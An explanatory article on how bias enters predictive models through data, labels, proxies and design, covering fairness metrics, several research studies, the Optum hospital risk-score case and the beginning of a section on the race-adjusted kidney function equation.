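# Fixing Biased AI Models by Changing Their Data, Inputs or Architecture

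## How bias in outputs arises from data and design

A predictive model is a computer program that estimates something unknown about a person from recorded facts. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate which patients will need extra care, and employers to rank job applicants. A model has *output bias* when its outputs systematically treat or serve groups of people differently and a stated metric shows the difference.

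The people responsible for a biased model can respond in two ways. *Monitoring* means measuring the running system's outputs by group and stepping in when they go wrong, without changing the model. *Redesign* means changing the data the model learns from, the outcome it predicts, the inputs it receives, or its structure and training method. A redesign can only work if it addresses the source of the bias, and there are several possible sources.

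### How a lender builds a model

A hypothetical lender wants to predict which loan applicants will fail to repay. It starts with *examples*, here the records of 30,000 past customers. Each example needs a *label*, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. The lender's files don't record whether a customer was unable to repay, so it uses the closest available record, whether the loan went to the collections department within two years. It then picks the *features*, the inputs the model may use, such as income, existing debts, years in the current job and postcode.

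Next comes the *architecture*, the structure of the model. One of the simplest, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A neural network passes the features through several layers of such sums, so it can fit more complicated patterns. *Training* sets the weights. A program compares the model's scores with the labels, computes a penalty for each example (the *loss*), and adjusts the weights to make the average penalty as small as possible:

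average loss = (loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example 30,000) ÷ 30,000

Training tries to make a quantity called the *objective* small. Finally, the lender chooses a *threshold*, such as 0.3. The system flags every applicant who scores above it, and the lender rejects them.

Developers normally test a model on records kept out of training. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe a similar process and warn that the people a model meets in use may not resemble those in its training and test records. This difference, called a *distribution shift*, can make a model perform worse in use than it did in testing.

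### Four places where bias gets in

The lender's records cover only people it has lent to. Suppose 27,000 of them belong to group A and 3,000 to group B, and many people in group B do seasonal work. The training data will hold few examples of how seasonal earners repay, so the model's scores for seasonal earners will be less reliable. Image collections have the same weakness. Suresh and Guttag report that about 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used training set, came from the United States and 2.1% from India. They also report that a model trained on ImageNet did worse on some categories, such as "bridegroom", when the pictures came from countries like India or Pakistan.

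The label can be wrong in a way that more records will not cure. Suppose the lender's staff send group B customers to collections after one missed payment but let group A customers miss three. The label now reflects what the staff did as well as what the borrowers did, and a model that predicted it perfectly would still overstate group B's risk. This is *label bias*: error that arises because the label departs from what one wants to know, and does so differently for different groups. (A hospital risk score that used medical costs to stand for medical need had the same fault.)

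Removing group membership from the features does not stop the model from using it. If group B lives mostly in certain districts, postcode reveals much of the same information, and postcode combined with job history reveals more. A feature or combination of features that reveals group membership is a *proxy*. Proxies do harm largely when the label is also biased. If the collections label overstates group B's risk, a model trained on postcode can learn to overstate risk specifically in group B's districts.

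Finally, bias can arise from the model and its objective. Training minimises average error, and nine in ten examples come from group A, so a small gain in accuracy for group A can outweigh a larger loss for group B. Logistic regression also has only one weight for "years in the current job", although a short time in a job may signal trouble in group A and ordinary seasonal work in group B. Suresh and Guttag call this aggregation bias, which means using one model for populations that need different treatment.

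Another kind of bias, historical bias, arises when the records are accurate but the world they describe is unfair. Repairing the records cannot fix this, so someone has to decide what the model ought to do.

A toy example shows why the source of bias matters. An engineer finds that a smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, and reduces the problem by adding many more pictures of women. A colleague whose hiring model rates women lower tries the same fix but sees no improvement, because the hiring labels are ratings by human assessors, and additional ratings contain the same prejudice.

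### Measuring output bias

Suppose the lender runs a trial. For a few months it lends to everyone, keeps the model's flags secret, and waits to see who repays. The counts come out like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Defaulted, flagged | 60 | 80 |
| Defaulted, not flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Repaid, flagged (wrongly) | 90 | 80 |
| Repaid, not flagged | 810 | 320 |

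Three metrics count the same wrongful flags and divide them by different totals.

| Metric | Definition | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate | Of the people who should not be flagged, the share who are | 90 ÷ 900 = 10% | 80 ÷ 400 = 20% |
| False discovery rate | Of the people who are flagged, the share who should not have been | 90 ÷ 150 = 60% | 80 ÷ 160 = 50% |
| False positive share | Of everyone in the group, the share wrongly flagged | 90 ÷ 1,000 = 9% | 80 ÷ 500 = 16% |

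A reliable borrower in group B is twice as likely to be wrongly refused as one in group A, yet the lender's flags are more often correct for group B applicants than for group A. The lender could truthfully publish either figure, but a reader who saw only one would get the wrong idea of which group is worse off.

*Calibration across groups* means that the same score corresponds to the same actual risk in each group. A proper check compares the groups at every score. As a rough check, the table shows that 40% of flagged applicants in group A defaulted (60 of 150), compared with 50% in group B (80 of 160). A flag corresponds to a different level of risk in each group, so the model is not calibrated. When the groups default at different rates, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy all metrics like these at once.

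Instead of using the false positive rate, researchers often call the desirable outcome "positive" and measure the *true positive rate*, which is the share of people meriting that outcome who receive it. Here 90% of group A's reliable borrowers would get a loan and 80% of group B's, a gap of 0.10. Another common measure, *demographic parity*, compares approval rates regardless of who would have repaid. Those rates are 85% for group A and 68% for group B.

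### What a redesign involves, and what it costs

A remedy has to fit the source. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, gave this idea a mathematical form by splitting each group's error into three parts:

error of a group = noise + bias + variance

"Bias" here has its narrow statistical sense, the error that remains because the model is too rigid to fit the group's pattern. Variance is the error that comes from learning from one limited sample rather than another, and noise is the error no model could avoid with the available features. If two groups differ mainly in variance, the developers should collect more records. If they differ mainly in noise, the developers need new features, and if they differ mainly in bias, they need a more flexible model. The paper also proves that when noise differs between groups, no model can equalise the errors without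 new information or a deliberate loss of accuracy somewhere.

The researchers tested the approach on US census data, predicting who earned more than $50,000. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap between men and women in false negatives (high earners whom the model missed) by 40%. They projected that a gap of about 0.04 would remain even with unlimited data, so some of the difference had another cause. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, and the researchers suggested that finer job categories might help. They treated biased labels as outside their scope, so their finding that more data reduced the gap assumes the labels were right.

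To get new records, the invented lender would have to lend to more people in group B, including some whom the model would refuse, then wait two years and absorb the defaults. Relabelling could be cheaper if the payment logs survive. Someone would go back through them and mark every customer who missed three payments, whatever the collections staff did. Without the logs, the true outcomes can't be recovered. *Reweighting* costs almost nothing. Training multiplies the loss on each group B example by nine, so that 3,000 examples count as much as 27,000. But it adds no information, and Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) note in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* that duplicating a small group's records, a method similar to reweighting, tends to make the model overfit to the few people in them.

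Dropping a feature is also easy, which makes it popular. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *A broader view of discrimination*, consider it a crude remedy when the feature is relevant to the outcome. Their example is a software company that ignores applicants' work on open-source projects because many of those projects are hostile to women. The company hires less skilled people on average, and it penalises the women who put up with the hostility and learned from the projects.

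Even a search among existing features can take a long time. In 2020 the US lender Upstart, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed to an investigation of Upstart's model, which used information such as the name of an applicant's college. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in approval rates between Black and white applicants, then trained models on many combinations of features to look for a fairer one. They found one that performed somewhat worse, but Upstart had already updated its model by the time the inquiry ended. Black, Naidu and colleagues describe the case in a 2023 paper reprinted in Black and Stoyanovich's course reader *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle*. They blame the investigators' method, which searched at only one point in the process without first trying to find the cause.

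Changing the architecture or the objective takes computing time and expertise. A developer might add a term to the objective that grows with the gap between groups, so that training trades accuracy against equality. Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested one widely used method of this general kind in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* and found that it took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

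### Monitoring finds bias but leaves its source in place

A lender could monitor its model by computing the metrics above every month from live decisions. If group B's false positive rate was too high, staff could review group B's refusals by hand, or the lender could raise the threshold for group B until the rates matched. Neither step would change the model. Staff would still send group B customers to collections early, postcodes would still indicate the group, and retraining would reproduce the pattern.

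Cruz and Hardt have strong evidence that adjusting a model's outputs can equalise error rates between groups as well as more elaborate methods do. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, using both ordinary training and several methods that alter the data or the training. They then took the most accurate model for each task and set a separate threshold for each group. At any given gap in error rates, this simple correction matched or beat the accuracy of every method they tested. Anyone who proposes a redesign only to equalise error rates on similar data would need to show why this correction isn't enough.

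Their finding comes only from tabular data, not images or text. The error rates also depend on the recorded labels. If the lender equalised errors measured against its collections label, it would equalise how well predictions match a label shaped by its own staff's unequal treatment. Separate thresholds also require the lender to use group membership in the decision itself. The Upstart investigators ruled out such methods at the start, apparently because they feared legal trouble.

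Developers have stopped maintaining many of the free software tools for detecting or reducing bias. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 62 of these tools and found that only 32% were still maintained.

### Why a redesigned model still needs measurement

Adding training data can make a model less accurate for some groups. Tan and colleagues took intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals, trained a model on 1,000 records from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another and measured the accuracy again for each ethnic group. The best choice of added hospital raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2% on average, and the worst lowered it by 4.1%. At one hospital, every addition improved accuracy for white and Black patients, but nearly every addition reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Choosing hospitals that raised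 a group's share of the data did not reliably improve accuracy for that group. The additions that helped tended to bring the average prediction for the group closer to its true average outcome, which developers can check only if they measure each group separately.

Adjusting the outputs afterwards did not make up for a poor choice of data either. When the researchers recalibrated the scores, the worst-case loss for "Other" patients grew from 3.4% to 13.0%.

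The choice of test data can make a bias-reduction method look fairer than it is. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares eight such methods that rely on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They looked much fairer on test sets with artificially balanced groups than on random samples, where the demographic parity gap was 138.4% larger on average and two other gap measures were 49.7% and 36.2% larger.

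A narrower gap also doesn't show which group gained and which lost. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) reports that on tabular data, remedies typically narrow gaps by raising the rate of favourable decisions for the disadvantaged group and lowering it for the advantaged one. Earlier work on image and language tasks found that both groups often end up worse off. Evaluations therefore need to report each group's rate as well as the gap. They also need a good baseline. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tested methods on seven datasets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training could match or surpass the specialised fairness methods, and that no single method was best in every case.

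### Which faults in the data do the most harm

Bias in AI is often blamed only on some group being missing from the data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this explanation by deliberately damaging the training data in five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images. In one series of trials, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's training examples. In another, they kept every example but changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable. They left the test data unchanged so that the effects of the damage would be visible, and ran each trial ten times.

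The table gives the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images. The last column measures proxies by how well a second model could use the remaining features to tell the two groups apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Data and grouping | Undamaged | Whole group removed | 20% of labels flipped | All labels flipped | Proxy strength |
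| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census income, by sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Census income, by marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Local crime rates, by race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, by race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German credit, by age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
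| Chest X-rays, by sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing an entire group widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two cases, census income by sex and chest X-rays. In the census data, flipping a fifth of women's favourable labels did as much harm as deleting every woman from the training set.

Proxies explain much of the variation between rows. When the features reveal the group clearly, the model can learn to associate the bad labels with that group, whose true positive rate then falls while the other group's holds steady. Where proxies are weak, as in the employment data, the bad labels affect both groups and the gap barely changes. The researchers confirmed this by deleting the most revealing features one at a time. As the proxies weakened, flipped labels had less effect on the gap.

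They also combined faults. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the gap was smaller in six of the eight rows when the disadvantaged group was left out of training entirely than when it was included. Results varied widely between runs, so in most rows the difference could be due to chance. The clearest case was marital status, where exclusion cut the gap by 0.13, give or take 0.06.

These findings may not fully carry over to real systems, because real prejudice does not flip labels at random, and the "undamaged" data may have held biased labels from the start. The study also covers just two image datasets, and a group whose pictures look very different from everyone else's could suffer more from being left out. Still, the findings are compatible with those of Tan and colleagues, who used a different approach and found that a larger share of the data did not reliably help a group. They also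 do not really contradict Chen and colleagues, who assumed sound labels and looked mainly at sample size.

Ceccon and colleagues do not conclude that inclusion is pointless. They advise developers to compare several possible labels before choosing one, and to prioritize testing over training when using scarce, well-annotated records from disadvantaged groups. They also warn that label bias is easy to miss when the training and test data share it. The lender would have this problem if it tested its model against the collections label.

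### Collecting new data remains largely untested

Most research on repairing data works with existing records. *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 79 papers on the subject, 41 primary studies and 38 surveys. Of the primary studies, 35 refine existing records, for instance by reweighting, relabelling, deleting or generating examples. The other six deal with acquiring new data, and none of the 41 combines the two approaches. Five of the six concern new examples, and the sixth discusses new features and labels but offers no working method for collecting them.

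The paper by Chen and colleagues is among the six, but even its 40% reduction came from using more or less of an existing census file, which did not require recruiting people or paying for their records. So there is little evidence on how much collecting new data narrows a gap, what it costs, or when it works better than reweighting. This is most a problem for label bias, because the evidence points to better labels as the remedy but the literature has no tested procedure for deciding which labels to collect. Deck and colleagues suspect that expense and uncertain returns deter researchers from collecting new data. Their review maps the methods without comparing how well they work, so it does not show that the 35 studies of existing records all succeeded.

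### Three questions for any repair

Judging whether a fix for bias worked requires knowing what the developers changed, whose data they used to measure the result, and whether the system was making or informing decisions about real people. A new label and a new set of weights can both be called "better data", but they address different faults. A test set from the developers' own files can share the fault it is meant to reveal, and a balanced one may differ greatly from the people the system will serve. Staff, applicants and changing circumstances can undo an improvement only when the system is in use, not in an experiment.

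## A hospital risk score: changing what the model predicts

Many US hospitals run care management programmes for patients with several serious illnesses. Dedicated nurses keep track of each patient, and the hospital sets aside extra primary care appointments, in the hope of dealing with problems before they become emergencies. These programmes are expensive, so places are limited, and hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. One widely used product was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. By industry estimates, such software scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

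*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reported that the score understated how ill Black patients were. Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial model closely, but these researchers had its inputs, scores and label, along with the patients' bills and medical records. They also tried a remedy with the company that made the model.

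### Equal scores, unequal health

The study took place at a large academic hospital, which scored its patients each time it enrolled people in the programme. The software automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It alerted primary care doctors only about patients above the 55th percentile. The doctors received background information from these patients' records and considered whether the programme would help them.

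The researchers looked at primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white and no other race. All of them had insurance, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers older people. The question was whether the score was calibrated across the two groups:

average Y of white patients with score R = average Y of Black patients with score R

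The answer depends on what Y stands for. The researchers tried two versions, the cost of the patient's care and the patient's health, both in the year that the score was meant to predict. They measured health mainly by counting active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or kidney failure.

With health as Y, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the software picked patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Among patients with equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier clinical research, the researchers estimated that the blood pressure gap corresponded to a 7.6% difference in death rates and the blood sugar gap to a 30%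 difference.

### How a model without race as an input produced the gap

The model's features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developers deliberately left out race, whereas the equation that US laboratories then used to estimate kidney function included it. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the year after those claims.

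With cost as Y, the model was close to calibrated, so checking it against that label would have revealed little wrong. At the median score, Black patients later incurred $5,147 in costs and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The bias arose because the relationship between cost and health differed for Black and White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year on average. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was $1,144. Black patients had lower bills for surgery and specialists but higher ones for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that they were getting less of the care that keeps an illness under control.

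Two hypothetical patients, one white and one Black, each have four chronic conditions. The white patient's care typically costs $12,000 a year and the Black patient's $10,200. A perfect cost model would predict those figures and put the Black patient lower in the queue. To reach the same place as the white patient, the Black patient would have to become ill enough for their care to cost another $1,800 a year.

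A patient who saw few specialists last year has few recorded procedures and low past costs. The model uses both as features, and they predict low spending again whatever the patient's race, so the model would not need a proxy for race either.

The averages for the whole sample follow the same pattern. Black patients had 58% more active conditions than white patients (1.90 against 1.20) but cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540), and their average risk score was almost the same (52nd percentile against 50th).

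Lack of insurance can't explain the spending gap, since everyone in the study was insured. The researchers point to obstacles such as transport, work and childcare, and to how Black patients and their doctors interact. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. The cost records were accurate, but they measured how much care patients received, and the hospital wanted to know how much they needed.

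The industry also usually judged risk models by how well they predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, did so in 2016 when it evaluated ten of the most widely used models, including this one. Ceccon and colleagues warned about this hidden label bias.

### The same model with a different label

To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer's team trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same training method each time and again leaving out race. The first predicted total cost. The second predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The team trained the models on two-thirds of the data and used the remaining third to see which patients each model placed in its top 3%.

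| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. (A later dataset-auditing method called AEquity used the same three labels as a test case, in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets*.)

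The researchers describe the three models' predictive performance as similar, which is fair except on total costs. The patients chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of total costs, against 16.5% for the cost model, so a hospital that only wanted to find its most expensive patients would do about a quarter worse with the chronic-conditions model. But care management doesn't generally reduce total costs. It increases some of them, such as primary care and help at home, and works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. On avoidable costs, which are closer to that purpose, the chronic-conditions model did almost as well as the cost model (18.2% against 18.7%), and it found many more of the chronic conditions.

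Relabelling took little work in this case because the hospital's records already contained the better label. Nobody had to recruit patients or wait years for outcomes, and the training method stayed the same. The difficult part is deciding what to predict. "But the hard part is: what is that other variable?" Obermeyer told Nature, in *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019).

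Counting chronic conditions is also an imperfect way to measure health. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that want to audit their own models, acknowledges that patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so people with poor access to care may have unrecorded illnesses. Blood test results are likewise missing for people who don't come in for tests. The guide recommends checking a model against several measures of health. If Black patients' illnesses go unrecorded more often, even the model with 26.7% Black patients in its top group would understate their needs.

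### The maker's own test, and a figure often confused with it

The researchers then contacted Optum, which repeated their analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The two sides then tried a remedy together. They kept the same patients, features and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758.

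This is stronger evidence than the hospital experiment in some ways. The dataset was about 75 times larger and came from across the country, and Optum had no obvious interest in confirming that its product was biased. But the new label partly measured health, as did the test, so a large improvement was to be expected. The dataset covered only commercially insured people, which leaves out patients on Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. The published result is a total, reported without the number of Black patients it covers, so it can't be converted into extra conditions per person or places in a programme.

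News reports on the study often also said that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase comes from a simulation at the one hospital, not from a retrained model. The researchers started with the patients above the 97th percentile, 17.7% of whom were Black. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, at which point 46.5% of the group was Black.

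The swaps relied on how ill the patients turned out to be, which no model can know in advance. The simulation therefore measures the size of the disparity, and a new label would probably recover only part of it. The chronic-conditions model, which had to make real predictions, reached 26.7% at the same percentile, well above the comparable cost model's 14.1% but well below the simulation's 46.5%.

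### Doctors corrected little of the bias

In a statement that Morse quotes in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusions "misleading". The company argued that the cost model was only one of many pieces of information that hospitals should use to select patients for help, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

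The objection is reasonable, since doctors did make many of the decisions, and the study has data on what they decided. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample. Obermeyer's team compared these patients with those that four other rules would have chosen for the same number of places. Two rules kept the hospital's actual enrolment rate within each percentile of the original score and changed only which patients in that percentile got the places. The other two ignored the original score and ranked everyone by one of the new models.

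| How patients are chosen | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random within each score band | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health within each score band | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

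Doctors do not appear to have corrected the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those they enrolled, compared with 18.3% under a lottery among people with similar scores, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.83). Selecting patients by predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%. The patients selected would also have had more than twice as many chronic conditions in total, so the gain for Black patients would not have come from passing over sicker white patients.

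A hospital could even have kept the old score and used predicted health only to choose among patients with similar scores. That would have achieved most of the improvement, reaching 26.9%.

The comparison is incomplete because doctors may have had good reasons for their choices that the records don't show, such as knowing that a patient would refuse to take part. Administrative rules also made some patients ineligible, such as those living in nursing homes. The table can't show how doctors would choose without a score, because the software selected which patients to bring to their attention. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that audits should always include a comparison with human decisions, and that in his team's unpublished work the algorithms were biased but the people were worse. The hospital's figures don't settle whether people or algorithms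 are more biased, but they do undercut Optum's argument, at least at this hospital, that the doctor's judgement would make up for a score based on cost.

### When an extra feature makes a biased label worse

A developer who can't get a better label still has to choose the features. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that the usual advice to include every available feature can fail when the label is biased. That advice assumes that a trained model will use only the features that help.

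The main example is a model that judges might use to decide whether to release someone after an arrest. The judge wants to know whether the person will commit another crime, but the records only show whether the police arrested them again. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on whether people commit crimes, but heavy policing makes an arrest more likely after any given crime, then that person has probably committed fewer crimes and is less likely to commit one in future. They are still more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on arrests will use their neighbourhood to raise their score when it should lower it.

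The general result needs a little notation. Let Y be the true outcome and Y′ the recorded label. X stands for the features already in the model and Z for the one that the developer might add. Let g be the best prediction of Y′ from X alone, and f the best prediction from X and Z together. The paper's theorem, slightly rearranged, gives the change in average squared error, measured against the true outcome, when the developer adds Z:

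E[(f − Y)²] − E[(g − Y)²] = E[Var(f | X)] − 2 × E[Cov(f, Y | X)]

The first term on the right measures how much Z spreads out the predictions for people who are otherwise alike, and is never negative. The second term depends on whether those people's true outcomes differ in the same direction as their predictions. If the predictions differ in the opposite direction, or in a way unrelated to the true outcomes, the error must go up.

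The rule is simpler for a single feature that enters the prediction linearly. The feature should be left out if, among people with the same X, it is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other, or not with the true outcome at all. A weak correlation with the true outcome in the same direction may not be enough to justify including it, because the feature helps only if twice the covariance exceeds the first term in the formula. If the label differs from the true outcome only by independent random error, the usual advice to include more information generally holds.

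Developers rarely have the true outcome, so they usually can't calculate the second term directly. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had this problem with records of 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. They had real data on later arrests but had to simulate later crimes. Including the location of the arrest made predictions of crime worse under some assumptions and better under others. For the hospital score, they had data on both costs and health, because Obermeyer's team had released an artificial dataset that imitates the real patient records.

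The researchers trained two models on the data to predict future cost. The larger one used 150 predictors, covering current health, past spending and demographic details, including race. The smaller one used only the 128 predictors that described current health. They then simulated programmes of different sizes, filled the places with each model's highest-scoring patients, and counted how many had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of these high-needs patients and more Black patients.

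Past spending is a plausible cause. Among equally ill people, those who spent more last year will probably spend more next year, but they won't necessarily be any sicker. But the experiment removed 22 predictors at once, including race, so it can't show which ones were responsible. The data were also artificial, although their creators designed them to preserve the statistical relationships in the original data.

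This result is compatible with the playbook, where Obermeyer and colleagues tell organisations to concentrate on the label rather than the inputs. They argue that a model trained on a biased label will be biased whichever features it uses, while race or postcode may improve a model that has the right label. The smaller model in the experiment still predicted cost, so removing features reduced the harm from the biased label but did not eliminate it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues themselves treat better data on the true outcome as the most direct remedy. Where that would be too expensive, they suggest collecting it for a small group of people, too few to train a model but enough to test which features help.

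### What happened to the product

New York regulators responded to the study almost at once. On 25 October 2019 the state's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, demanding that the company show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that the cost model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do", according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. The company also said the product used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care. The model did predict cost well, and the researchers had never disputed that. They objected that hospitals were using predicted cost to decide who needed help.

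Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker also wrote to two federal agencies and to UnitedHealth, Blue Cross Blue Shield, Cigna, Humana and Aetna to ask how they were dealing with biased algorithms. Wyden's office announced the letters in *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*.

When the study came out, the researchers were working unpaid with Optum and hoped that the improvements would go into a later version of the product. More than four years later, at a February 2024 hearing, Obermeyer testified that he and the company's technical staff had rebuilt the model to predict a different outcome, and that the new version was much less biased (Senate Finance Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, 2026). But he said it was "not totally clear" whether Optum was selling that version or the original. KFF Health News also reported that the algorithm's status was unclear,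 in *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash*.

There is also little evidence about other companies. Obermeyer told the senators that none of the companies with cost-predicting models had publicly disavowed them. He was firmer in his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024), which stated that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today", and that many developers still described cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He did not name the products. At the hearing, Senator Wyden offered a rough guess that 100 million patients were still affected. Asked to confirm this, Obermeyer said only that he believed the models were still in use and had seen no evidence that they had been withdrawn.

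One rival, the actuarial firm Milliman (2020), tested two of its own diagnosis-based risk models for Medicare patients against the study's definition of bias and found no sign of it. The test was not independent, and it covered an older population than the hospital study did. In the playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues report that they found the same problem when they repeated their analysis with other organisations, and that a badly chosen label was the most common cause of bias they found. Their examples include emergency departments that rank patients partly by the resources they are likely to use, and clinics that predict missed appointments without separating patients who chose not to come from those who couldn't get there.

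No one appears to have published measurements of who received care management, or how their health changed, before and after a hospital switched from a cost label to a health label. The 84% reduction comes from stored records, and it is not known whether any patient has gained a place in care management because of the change in label.

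## The kidney function equation: removing race as an input

US laboratories use an equation to estimate kidney function. Researchers can trace how its redesign affected patients because a national registry records who is waiting for a transplant and who receives one. Unlike the hospital risk score, the original equation had a sound label, and its developers included race on purpose.

### Estimating kidney function from a blood test

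The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid, in millilitres, that the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it means injecting a substance such as iohexol and tracking how quickly the body clears it. Doctors usually use an estimate instead, the eGFR, which a laboratory calculates from creatinine, a waste compound that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. The estimate is rough because creatinine also varies with muscle mass, diet and some medicines, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* (Shrestha, Haq and colleagues, 2024) points out.

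An eGFR equation is a very small predictive model. Its label is directly measured GFR, and its features are creatinine, age, sex and, until 2021, race. The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) fitted the 2009 version to 8,254 people from 10 studies and tested it on 3,896 people from 16 studies, according to *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in observational and interventional studies*.

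In earlier studies, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than other participants with the same measured GFR. The 2009 equation dealt with this through a multiplier:

eGFR of a Black patient = 1.159 × eGFR of any other patient with the same creatinine, age and sex

An older, also widely used equation from 1999 had a multiplier of 1.210 for Black patients. Its developers attributed the difference to greater average muscle mass among Black people. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, call that a misconception with no evidence behind it. The studies behind the 1999 adjustment also included few Black patients, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Laboratories nonetheless applied the multiplier to everyone recorded as Black, whatever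 their build.

### What the multiplier did at the threshold of 20

Donated kidneys are scarce in the United States, and time on the waiting list largely determines who gets the next one. Howell (2023), in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, reproduces the rule that the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets for adults. A patient's waiting time starts on the earliest of three dates: the day they register, if their GFR is already 20 or lower; the day it later falls to 20; or the day they began regular dialysis.

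For two patients of the same age and sex with the same creatinine, the equation might give 18 before any adjustment. The patient who isn't Black can register and start accruing time. The Black patient's result is 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, which is above the cutoff of 20, so that patient accrues no time until the unadjusted figure drops to 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159) or dialysis begins. Someone losing two points a year would take about 16 months to fall from 20 to 17.3, and someone whose kidneys were failing more slowly could lose several years.

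### Refitting the equation

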